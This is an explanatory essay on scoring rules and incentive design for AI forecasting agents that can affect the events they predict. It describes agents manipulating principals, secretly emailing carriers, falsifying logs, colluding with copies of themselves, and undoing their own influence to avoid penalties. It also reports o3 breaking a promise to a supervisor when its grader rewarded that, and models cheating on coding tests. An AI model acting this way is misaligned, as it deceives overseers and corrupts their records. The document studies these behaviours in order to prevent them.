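*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyzes a similar problem, in which an AI agent's stated confidence determines how much it may do alone. The agent's principal scores every forecast against the outcome, but the agent also gets a task reward that depends on approval. Suppose the agent has a 0.7 chance of success and needs to report 0.8 for approval. Under the quadratic score, exaggerating lowers its score by 0.01 on average, so it will exaggerate if approval is worth more than that.

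### Making two predictors compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and lets the principal take the best plan every time, but scores at least two predictors against each other. If s is an ordinary strictly proper score and the company carries out plan a, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(i's forecast for a, outcome) − average of s(j's forecast for a, outcome) over the other predictors j.

With two predictors, each receives its own score minus the other's, so the payments always add up to zero. A predictor can't change its rival's forecast, so once the company has chosen a plan, the rival's score is a deduction outside the predictor's control. The predictor therefore does best by forecasting honestly for that plan. A more predictable plan raises both scores equally and a less predictable one lowers them equally, so steering the company's choice leaves the difference at zero.

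The company also needs a way to combine conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favorable forecast for each plan and chooses the plan that looks best under those forecasts. The table applies this rule to carriers A and B, using the log score and true chances of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Any forecast not listed in the table is honest.

| First predictor | Second predictor | Company books | First predictor's expected payment |
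|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 |
| Reports 0.2 for A | Honest | A | −0.223 |
| Reports 0.2 for A | Reports 0.2 for A | B | 0 |
| Honest | Reports 0.6 for B | B | 0.253 |

If only one predictor understates A's chances, it loses money because the company believes its honest rival. If both do, the company books B and each predictor gets zero, but either could earn 0.223 by forecasting honestly. If both exaggerate B's chances, either could gain by correcting its own forecast while the other's exaggeration still led the company to book B. Hudson proves more generally that in every equilibrium the company takes its best plan and all the predictors forecast that plan honestly.

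A company that is unwilling to ignore the less favorable of two forecasts can use their average instead, provided its preferences meet a standard consistency condition that anyone who maximizes expected value satisfies. With three or more predictors, a single honest one may be unable to move the average far enough to correct the others. The company can also pick one predictor at random and follow that predictor's advice.

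Predictors have no strict reason to be honest about plans the company won't choose, though if one makes a very large error, a rival may be able to get that plan chosen and win. The company could reward honesty about every plan by always choosing one on which the forecasts differ, but then a tiny random disagreement could lead it to pick a terrible plan. A better option is to randomize only among plans it finds acceptable. Hudson shows that, under certain conditions on how the company randomizes, the predictors then forecast all of those plans honestly. The company never has to risk a disastrous plan, as it would in the kind of decision market Chen and colleagues designed.

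The uniqueness theorem shows that, among symmetric scoring rules, only those with the zero-sum form can achieve this kind of honesty for every possible set of preferences. The principal may add a term that depends on the other predictors' forecasts, since that doesn't change what a predictor should report. Hudson concludes that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer has to build them in. The theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric payments, such as shares in the company's profit.

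### What happened in training

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A neural network with random settings determined the true chance of each outcome. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences read the forecasts and was more likely to choose actions with a higher expected value. Hudson trained the models on the log score and set up the training to reward them for changing the principal's choice.

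The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the model produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other.

The model with ordinary training became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose, because it steered the principal toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. The manipulation also reinforced itself. The less accurate the model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the principal from choosing that action, and training discouraged corrections that would have made the action look attractive. With both zero-sum versions, accuracy rose for chosen actions and for all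 actions, and the principal's utility kept rising.

The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Hudson compared the same two zero-sum versions with training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice, as training on historical data would. The version with two different forecasts removed the manipulation faster than ignoring the effect did, and reached higher accuracy and utility. It also did better than the frozen-copy version, but not by a statistically significant margin. Hudson's tentative explanation is that when the two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate one gains if the principal picks that action, so neglected actions get another chance to be chosen.

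The frozen-copy result follows almost directly from the formula. Identical forecasts give a difference of zero for every action, so training gives the model no signal to change the choice, and the model behaves much as if the developers had removed that signal. The version with two different forecasts is stronger evidence, because its predictors could disagree. The results held when the principal averaged the forecasts, when more than two predictors competed, and when the quadratic score replaced the log score. But these models learned to manipulate only because the training rewarded it directly. The experiment doesn't show how a model that plans its own strategy would respond to competition, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments with real data.

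### When the predictors know different things

The zero-sum proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both carriers, and the company averages the forecasts. If the first predictor is honest, the company books A and each predictor gets zero. If it instead reports 0.2 for A, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B, so the company books B. The first predictor then earns −0.562 − (−0.693) = 0.131, exactly what a single agent gained from the same lie, so adding an uninformed rival provides no protection.

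In the simulation, random differences between forecasts didn't lead to dishonesty, but they weren't lasting differences in knowledge. Hudson considers private information a gap in the theory, though a less worrying one when both predictors are part of the same model.

Using two copies of one model gives the predictors the same information, but it makes collusion easier. The payments add up to zero, so colluding can't change the copies' combined pay. If both report 0.2 for A, each gets zero, the same as if both had been honest. One copy could earn 0.223 by deviating alone, but a model that expects its copy to make the same choice would see no gain in deviating. Any small preference for carrier B, perhaps a habit left over from earlier training, could then determine what both copies report. The company could use separately trained models instead, but they would be more likely to have different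 information.

### When the plan leaves something open

A forecast can still influence the result if the description of a plan is too coarse. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but doesn't specify the meal. A predictor can say that the diner won't enjoy a certain restaurant, which leads the diner to order something cheap there.

Competition between predictors doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose carrier A would be on time with probability 0.7, but the warehouse frees a dock if either predictor reports 0.9, which raises the probability to 0.9. If one predictor reports 0.9 and its rival reports 0.7, the first earns 0.116 on average, because its report made its own forecast accurate and its rival's inaccurate. The company can prevent this by asking about "carrier A with a free dock" and "carrier A without one" as separate plans.

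The number of possible plans grows quickly as they are described in more detail, but the company doesn't have to compare them all individually. It can split them into two groups, ask what would happen if it continued the search within each, keep the better group, and repeat until one plan is left. With 1,024 plans, this takes ten comparisons. Hudson shows that one comparison can be enough if a separate predictor first predicts which plan the company will choose. The company then compares that plan with all the others as a group.

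However the plans are described, a predictor can still act after the company has chosen one. Suppose the company books carrier A, and both predictors would honestly report a 0.5 chance of on-time arrival. One of them secretly emails the carrier, which raises the chance to 0.9, and reports 0.9. Its expected log score is −0.325, while its unsuspecting rival's is −0.693. The difference of 0.368 is as large as the gain a single agent would make under the ordinary log score. If the rival knew about the email, it would also report 0.9 and the gain would disappear. Zero-sum scoring therefore removes the reward for influence that every predictor can foresee, but gives each of them a reason to act in secret.

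## Setting payments when the forecaster can act on the event

Even when predictors compete, each still has a reason to email the carrier in secret. A company that still wants to score predictions against the real arrival can try to set its payments so that the agent has no reason to interfere. It can pay so little that interfering isn't worth the effort, or pay extra for on-time arrivals so that the agent never profits from a delay.

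### Keeping the stake small

If the company multiplies the shipment payment by k, the agent gains 0.16k instead of 0.16 by raising the chance of on-time arrival from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose a human forecaster would have to spend $50 worth of time on the phone to the carrier to do this. If a perfect forecast pays $100, the call gains the forecaster only $16 and isn't worth making. It becomes worthwhile when a perfect forecast pays more than $312.50.

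*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) analyses when outside costs and rewards can outweigh a market's incentives. In its model, two employees choose between high and low effort each week and bet on whether their project will succeed. High effort also has a cost or reward outside the market. If this is large enough, both employees work exactly as hard as they would have without the market. For example, in a two-week project where one employee has a quarter of the influence and the other has the rest, a cost of more than about 0.28 for a week's high effort is enough, when forecasts score between −1 and 1. If effort is free and unrewarded, the employees may slack off and misreport. The model simplifies how each employee learns from the other's forecasts, and the paper doesn't test it with real workers.

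Effort is nearly free for an AI agent. If sending an email costs it a tenth of a cent, the company can't pay more than about 0.6 cents for a perfect forecast without making the email profitable. At that price, the agent also has no reason to look up the truck's location if the lookup costs more than the email.

Small gains also add up. If one email gets priority for 1,000 shipments, it earns the agent an extra $1.60 even at a stake of one cent per forecast. A cap on total pay doesn't solve this, because the agent still profits from influencing outcomes until it reaches the cap, and after that it has no reason to forecast carefully. For a model in training, the size of the stake may not matter, since many reinforcement learning methods rescale rewards before using them.

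Market operators can limit how much each trader bets, as Huang and Shoham proposed in 2014. Di and colleagues point out that a trader who reaches the limit may be unable to reveal everything they know.

### Adding a bonus for on-time arrival

Instead of shrinking the payment, the company can tilt the payment curve with a bonus for on-time arrival, as in the original shipment example. With a bonus of b, the agent earns

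1 − (y − p)² + by.

The bonus doesn't depend on the report p, so the agent still does best by reporting the true chance. If that chance is q, an honest agent's expected pay is

1 − q + q² + bq.

The slope of this curve, 2q − 1 + b, is lowest at q = 0, where it equals b − 1. If b is at least 1, the curve never falls as the chance of on-time arrival rises, so the agent never gains by lowering that chance. The table shows the expected pay for three sizes of bonus.

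| True chance of on-time arrival | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 |

A bonus of 0.5 is too small to deter sabotage. An agent whose truck has a 0.2 chance of being on time can raise its expected pay from 0.94 to 1.00 by canceling the pickup and reporting a probability of 0. With a bonus of 1, canceling would lower its expected pay by 0.04.

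The larger bonus also works if the agent acts after submitting its forecast. For any report p, an on-time arrival then pays 2p more than a late one, so the agent never prefers a delay.

If the truck is as likely to be late as on time, the bonus of 1 raises the expected pay from 0.75 to 1.25. The company could deduct a flat fee to recover the difference, but an agent that reports 1 earns nothing if the truck is late, so with the fee it would owe the company money. This matters less in training, where developers can freely give a model negative rewards.

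### Rules that never reward sabotage

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives agents no incentive to do things the principal doesn't want. They characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property.

With two outcomes, the payment curve must never fall as the better outcome becomes more likely, a condition the bonus meets. Equivalently, whatever the agent reported, it must earn at least as much for an on-time arrival as for a late one.

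With three or more outcomes, the condition is much more restrictive. Suppose on-time goods are worth 1, late goods 0.5 and lost goods 0. A guaranteed delay is worth as much to the company as a 50-50 gamble between on-time arrival and loss. If the agent expected more pay for the guaranteed delay, it would cause one even when a gamble with slightly better odds was worth more to the company. So if the agent can bring about any mix of outcomes, its expected pay must be the same for every mix with the same average value. The company can therefore reward it only for stating that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer found the same limit for forecasts about a recommended plan.

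Shi and colleagues also consider agents with limited actions and principals with uncertain preferences. In the shipment example, a limit on the agent's actions allows a smaller bonus. If the agent can't push the chance of on-time arrival below 0.4, a bonus of 0.2 is enough, because the payment curve then doesn't fall at any probability the agent can bring about.

### Why several agents cost more

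In a prediction market that uses a scoring rule, each agent earns its own score minus the previous agent's. Suppose the current forecast gives a 0.8 probability that a truck will be on time. An agent can earn 0.04 by raising the forecast to 1 and making sure the truck is on time, or 0.64 by lowering it to 0 and canceling the pickup. Adding a bonus to the scoring formula doesn't change this incentive, because the bonus appears in both the agent's score and the previous agent's, so it cancels out.

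The company therefore has to pay each agent a separate bonus of at least twice the amount by which that agent lowers the forecast. Here the minimum would be 1.6, and a bonus of 2 would be enough in every case. Without bonuses, a market that starts at 0.5 costs the company at most 0.25 in total, however many agents trade. If each agent gets a bonus of 2, an on-time arrival costs the company another 20 with ten agents and another 200 with a hundred.

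Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of even the best principal-aligned mechanism relative to an ordinary one rises in proportion to the number of agents. A company with two forecasters may be able to afford that, but a market open to the public probably can't.

### Forecasting one's own work

The same approach works when the forecast is a quantity, such as the number of days a task will take. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a worker who can predict how long a task will take but can also slow down. Suppose a task takes either two or six days at full speed, with equal probability. If the company deducts the squared error of the forecast, a worker at full speed does best to forecast four days and loses 4 points whether the task takes two days or six. The worker can avoid any loss by forecasting six days and slowing down whenever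 the task would take only two.

Let x be the actual time and z the forecast, and suppose no task takes more than ten days. One rule in the family that Bacon and colleagues derive pays

100 − 20x + 2xz − z².

The worker's best forecast is still the average time. But each extra day now lowers the worker's score by 20 − 2z points, where z is the forecast in days, so delay never raises the score when the forecast is ten days or less. The worker averages 36 points by working at full speed and 16 by always taking six days.

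If one person forecasts and another does the work, the company also has to check whether they can gain by colluding. Suppose a manager loses the squared error of the forecast, and the worker earns twice the forecast, minus the actual time in days. Separately, the manager wants to be accurate and the worker wants to finish quickly. But if they agree to forecast ten days for a four-day task and then take ten, the worker's pay rises from 4 to 10 and the manager's forecast is exactly right. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues require that the pair's combined pay also reward an accurate forecast and never rise with the time taken. The same check would apply to a company that has one AI agent forecast deliveries and another arrange them.

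The model assumes that a worker can't report an unfinished task as finished. An agent that could falsify the completion record would earn more by doing so, because the rule rewards speed.

### What the bonus leaves open

With a bonus of 1, the agent gains 0.56 from hurrying the truck, up from 0.16. The company may welcome a polite email to the carrier, but the agent could also get other customers' parcels bumped or press the driver to speed. The bonus also strengthens the agent's incentive to enter a false on-time arrival in the scanner log, which earns it 2.00 if it reports 1.

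As with profit shares, the company has to know which outcome it prefers. If the warehouse floods and the company would rather receive the goods next week, the agent still earns the bonus for delivering them on Friday.

An outside bet can outweigh the bonus. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 2 if the truck is late. If the truck is equally likely to be late or on time, the agent expects 1.25 from the company and 1.00 from the bet. If it cancels the pickup and reports 0, it gets 1.00 from the company and 2.00 from the bet, a gain of 0.75. To remove this incentive, the company would need a bonus of 3, or in general 1 plus the size of the bet. The company can't calculate this bonus for a bet it doesn't know about, so it may have to ban outside bets as well.

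A second forecasting job can have a similar effect. Suppose a customer also pays the agent to forecast whether the same truck will be on time, using the ordinary quadratic score without a bonus. If the truck has a 0.2 chance of being on time, the agent expects a total of 1.88 from its two clients. It can raise this to 2.00 by canceling the pickup, even though the company's own payment scheme is principal-aligned.

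### How much manipulation to expect in markets

Since bonuses for every trader are expensive, most markets do without them. Economic models can suggest how traders who control the outcome will behave.

Ottaviani and Sørensen modeled a corporate market in which employees with different beliefs move a project's odds in opposite directions. In their model, each additional unit of effort costs an employee more than the last. The equations imply that each employee stops adding effort when the cost of slightly more effort equals the gap between their belief and the market price, divided by their risk aversion.

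Suppose the price is 0.20, one trader believes the chance of success is 0.50, and the other believes it is about 0.06. If risk aversion is 1 and effort costs half its square, the optimist raises the log-odds by 0.30 and the pessimist lowers them by 0.14. Together they move the price from about 0.18 to 0.20, and nearly half of the optimist's effort cancels the pessimist's. The optimist pushes harder because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability more when it is near one half. The paper does not measure how much manipulation occurs in practice.

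Traders can also end up cooperating. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* analyzes a market on the average rating that two people, Alice and Bob, will give. Each has a private opinion. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both submit a rating of 0 or 1. If Bob doesn't trade, he rates honestly.

Under the quadratic score, with a starting price of 0.5, Alice can move the price to 0.75 and rate 1. Bob can then earn 0.0625 by moving the price to 1 and also rating 1. He could earn the same amount by moving it back to 0.5 and rating 0, and if Alice had gone past 0.75, he would earn more by doing that than by agreeing with her. She therefore stops at 0.75, which leaves him just enough profit to agree and gives her three quarters of their combined gain. They don't need to communicate, because Bob can infer Alice's rating from the price. The final price predicts the outcome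 exactly, but the ratings may not reflect what either of them thinks.

Alice's price reflects her honest expectation only if Bob is unlikely to trade. For example, if she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Bob's honest rating would be 1, they collude unless his chance of trading is below about 5 percent. In the model, each person has half the control over the result, and Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives where individuals have less influence.

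*Instructor Rating Markets*, by Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, reports a field experiment that found much less manipulation than one might expect from this model. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, 198 people traded on the ratings that students would give the instructors of ten classes in fall 2010. They used virtual money and competed for prizes of up to $150. Some classes had only three to five raters, so a single student could noticeably change the result.

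For the seven computer science classes, the ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the university's official evaluations, which didn't affect anyone's bets. That makes widespread dishonest rating unlikely, though seven classes are a small sample. The researchers also looked for groups of students who gave the same rating and each made at least 1,000 units of virtual money from it. They found one apparent case of collusion, in which three students bet against an instructor, gave low ratings and made about 9,000 units in total. Some pairs of students made smaller profits, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these students had manipulated the ratings on purpose.

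In slides on the experiment, Das (2013) suggests that the ratings may have been honest because the students were altruistic or because the prizes were too small to make manipulation worthwhile. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a company couldn't rely on either with an AI agent that optimizes only its score and can act with almost no effort.

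## Measuring and penalizing an agent's effect on the outcome

A company that can't count on altruism or small stakes can measure how much its agent changes the outcomes and deduct that amount from the agent's pay. The measurement usually requires data from hundreds of shipments, and the deduction depends on what the company assumes would have happened otherwise.

### Comparing shipments with and without the agent

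The company can detect influence with a randomized experiment:

1. Choose a baseline for comparison. The company can leave the forecast unpublished, take away the agent's tools, or have a substitute agent do the forecasting.
2. Decide at random, for each shipment, whether the agent works as usual or the baseline applies.
3. Record the arrivals from a source the agent can't edit.
4. Compare the on-time rates of the two groups.
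5. If the rates differ, search the action logs for what the agent did differently.

The random draw matters because an accurate agent gives high forecasts to trucks that would have been on time anyway. Trucks with high forecasts therefore arrive on time more often than trucks with low ones, even if nobody reads the forecasts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, remove this correlation by assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups. Readers get useless predictions during the test, so it suits the period before a model goes into use. Withholding some real forecasts, as a counterfactual oracle does, is less disruptive.

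Each baseline detects a different kind of influence. Withholding the forecast shows the influence of the report, but not the effect of emails that the agent sends either way. Taking away the agent's tools shows the effect of those emails. Comparing the agent with a substitute measures only the difference between the two, so it detects no influence if both hurry their trucks equally. The company can also vary publication and tools separately. If 50 percent of trucks are on time with neither, 60 percent with publication alone, and 80 percent with tools alone, then the tools have more influence than publication.

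The company has to read the logs as cautiously as the forecasts. The trucks that the agent emailed the carrier about may already have been running late, so their on-time rate is weak evidence of the emails' effect. The company can learn more by blocking a random half of the emails and comparing the on-time rates of trucks whose emails were blocked with those of trucks whose emails were sent.

The comparison can be distorted when the agent's actions also affect the baseline group. If one email speeds up all the company's trucks, the baseline group improves too and the measured difference shrinks. If the agent gets one truck priority by bumping another of the company's trucks, the measured difference is too large. Randomizing whole depots or weeks reduces both errors but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

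An agent that hurries half the trucks and delays the other half leaves the overall on-time rate unchanged. Gower-Winter and Krempl's test can miss such effects because it assumes that predictions affect all cases alike. The company can detect them by collecting the agent's forecasts and then randomly deciding whether to give it its tools. Of the trucks the agent expects to be on time, 90 percent might then arrive on time when it has the tools and 50 percent when it doesn't. If the agent merely had better information, its forecasts would be equally accurate in both groups.

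### How many shipments the test needs

Let p and r be the true on-time rates in the two groups. The number of shipments needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power). For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

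| What the agent does | On-time rate | Shipments per group | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurries every truck a lot | 50% to 90% | 17 | 0.16 |
| Hurries every truck a little | 50% to 60% | 385 | 0.01 |
| Hurries one truck in ten a lot | 50% to 54% | 2,450 | 0.016 |
| Hurries every truck very slightly | 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 0.0001 |

An agent that concentrates on one truck in ten gains more than an agent that hurries every truck a little, but the company needs about six times as many shipments to detect its effect.

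Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives a sample size of about 190 cases per group for detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent, but a test of that size would detect it only about half the time. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available cases. In data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random, an item's position affected men's clicks. The effect was so small, and clicks so rare, that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52 percent of the time.

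This method can't detect influence on a single important event. If an agent forecasts that a factory will open in June and it does, the company has one outcome and no comparison group, so no calculation on that outcome will show whether the agent caused it. The company can still search the agent's logs or test the agent on many similar events.

### Withholding predictions from people

The company can withhold fewer than half its forecasts. If it publishes nine in ten, it can detect the shift from 50 to 60 percent with about 220 withheld forecasts and 2,000 published ones.

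*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar arrangement for medical risk scores. When doctors use a score to prevent illness, a new version trained on the results can underestimate the risk to patients who go untreated. The remedy is a holdout set, a group of patients whose care the score does not guide. The total cost grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N, so a population 1,000 times as large would have at most about 100 times the cost.

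Withholding a useful score from patients in a holdout set can harm them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that the more a patient would lose by having no score, the more damage an inaccurate score would do, so a holdout set is hardest to justify where it is most needed. The paper accepts withholding scores without consent in some settings, provided the predicted outcome would not cause immediate serious harm. It also discusses randomizing whole clusters of patients, so that everyone in a cluster gets the same care. Asking for volunteers avoids some of the ethical problems but produces a biased sample.

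*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes one such experiment, a hospital trial with 15,965 patients. An AI system read the patients' electrocardiograms, and doctors received its warnings about high-risk patients only in a randomly chosen group. In that group, 3.6 percent of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent in the other. Most of the reduction was among patients the system had classed as high risk, so its warnings helped to prevent the outcome it predicted.

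A second trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, found no significant difference in deaths. In the group whose doctors saw the AI results, 4.3 percent of patients died, compared with 4.5 percent in the other group. About 17 percent of patients in each group had a follow-up heart scan, so there was little sign that doctors had acted on the AI results.

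Such experiments measure how much influence a predictor exerted, which may be less than it could exert. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's power by how far it could change people's outcomes, so the effect of any one action is a lower limit on that power. Its example is search advertising, where moving an ad from the second slot to the first increases clicks per view by 0.0048, or about 21 percent. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the design of a randomized experiment that uses a browser extension to measure the effect of position.

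### Testing whether a training method rewards influence

Developers can also test a training method before anyone uses the resulting agent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces two small tests in which a learner can improve its later scores by changing what it will face next. The tests check which training methods lead the learner to act on this incentive and which keep it hidden, meaning that the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

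In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. A learner fails the test if it accepts that error to make the next round easier to predict.

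The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect.

Learners with ordinary training almost always passed. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. Failures were more common in large groups and when replacement was frequent. The reward was the same under both kinds of training.

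Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test in three of five runs without any selection among learners, so selection was not the only cause. An agent that mostly repeats its moves usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It can therefore credit its current move with a reward that came from the previous one.

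As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. In shipping, for example, twenty agents would rotate among twenty depots each day. If an agent spent Monday making one depot more predictable, the agent that arrived on Tuesday would get the benefit. Swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although some small groups with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

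Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation. There, showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed the users more. Among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping also can't remove a benefit that arrives on the same day, such as the higher score from an email about Monday's truck.

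### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that pursues a high score and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the score rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its output. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used this procedure:

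1. Generate thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and memos, which state that the grader rewards one behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behavior.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates. The documents need an opposing preference because a model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks in code may infer that users like them too.

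To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that other developers had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap for one coding style was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to cheat. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap grew over the run when the grader was one of the two parties and changed much less when it wasn't. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the work. The latest version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the work, and 9 percent when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For the earliest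 version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), cautions that the o3 results come from a single training run and that most tasks were short. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents.

The shipping company could adapt the test by training one copy of its agent on documents saying that the grader rewards accuracy however the agent achieves it, but that dispatchers want the trucks left alone. It would train a second copy on documents saying that the grader deducts points for interfering, but that dispatchers welcome it. If the first copy sends many more emails to carriers than the second, the agent's restraint depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

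### Setting the penalty

Suppose the company estimates how far the agent moved the chance of on-time arrival, in either direction, and pays

score − λ × estimated influence,

where λ is the price of influence. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 is a shift of 0.4 and gains the agent 0.16. The penalty cancels this gain when λ is 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, so λ must be at least 0.4. If the company catches only a quarter of such cases, the expected penalty is a quarter as large and λ must be at least 1.6.

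Other trucks need a higher penalty rate λ. An agent that raises the chance from 0.9 to 1 gains 0.09 for a shift of only 0.1, so λ must be at least 0.9. The slope of the quadratic payment curve never exceeds 1, so a λ of 1 removes the gain from any shift if the company measures every shift correctly. If the company catches only one shift in four, λ must be 4.

A high penalty rate, λ, also magnifies measurement errors. The company can't observe a single truck's chance of arriving on time, so it has to estimate the agent's influence by comparing the on-time rates of two groups. With 20 trucks in each group and a true on-time rate of 50 percent, luck alone produces an average difference of about 13 percentage points. At a λ of 1, an innocent agent would lose about 0.13 per shipment on average, nearly as much as a manipulating agent could gain. With 385 trucks in each group, the loss falls to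 about 0.03. The company could ignore differences small enough to be luck, but then the agent could influence shipments up to that limit without penalty.

### Choosing what counts as no influence

The same behavior can bring a large penalty or none, depending on the baseline. Suppose the agent publishes a forecast but sends no emails. The warehouse frees a dock because of the forecast, and the truck has a 0.9 chance of being on time.

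| Baseline | Chance under the baseline | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes a forecast | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The agent publishes its forecast but has no tools | 0.9 | 0 |
| A substitute agent publishes a forecast | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Last month's on-time rate | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The last baseline also blames the agent for any change in the weather since last month.

A path-specific payment would only stop rewarding the agent for moving the truck, whereas a penalty gives it a reason to keep the truck's chances at the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how this can go wrong. They studied impact penalties, which apply to an agent's effects on its whole environment instead of one outcome. Their agent receives its task reward minus a multiple of the distance between the current state and a baseline state.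 They compared three baselines:

- **The starting state.** In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who will eat it. Eating the dish is an irreversible change, so the agent takes it off the belt, although this has nothing to do with its task.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise break it. An intact vase now differs from the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.
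- **What would have happened without the agent's latest action.** The agent pays for each action once, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed harm, the designer has to simulate what would follow with and without the action.

A shipping agent could undo its own influence in the same way. Suppose the warehouse frees a dock whenever it gets a forecast, which raises the chance of on-time arrival from 0.5 to 0.7. If λ is 1 and the baseline is an unpublished forecast, an agent that reports 0.7 earns 0.79 minus a penalty of 0.2, or 0.59. It can earn 0.75 instead by asking the carrier to slow the truck until the chance of on-time arrival falls back to 0.5, and then reporting 0.5.

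The penalty should also grow with the size of the effect. If it depends only on whether the agent can restore the baseline, it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much harder the agent has made each possible state to reach, and average the results. A flat fine for interfering with a truck would have the same weakness, since an agent that had already sent one email would be fined no more for sending ten.

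Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, address recommenders that change what users like. They use two baselines, a user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random. The recommender earns credit for how much its items appeal to the user's actual preferences and to each set of baseline preferences. The table shows the average results in a simulation:

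| Recommender trained for | Appeal to actual preferences | Appeal to initial preferences | Appeal to preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got about 30 percent less engagement, while the total of the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The researchers had trained it on that total, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked. The first baseline penalizes every change of mind, including those that would have happened anyway. The second allows for some natural change, but random recommendations also influence people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any such list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless recommendations.

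A company can't observe real users' preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them. In the simulation, a model trained on users' past choices ranked the two recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's appeal under the random baseline, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09.

### Dividing the blame among several agents

Suppose two agents forecast whether the same truck will arrive on time, and both email the carrier. One email is enough to raise the chance of on-time arrival from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second adds nothing. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" a person's act. Under that test, neither agent caused the shift, because the other agent's email would still have given the truck priority. Neither agent is penalized, and each keeps its gain of 0.16.

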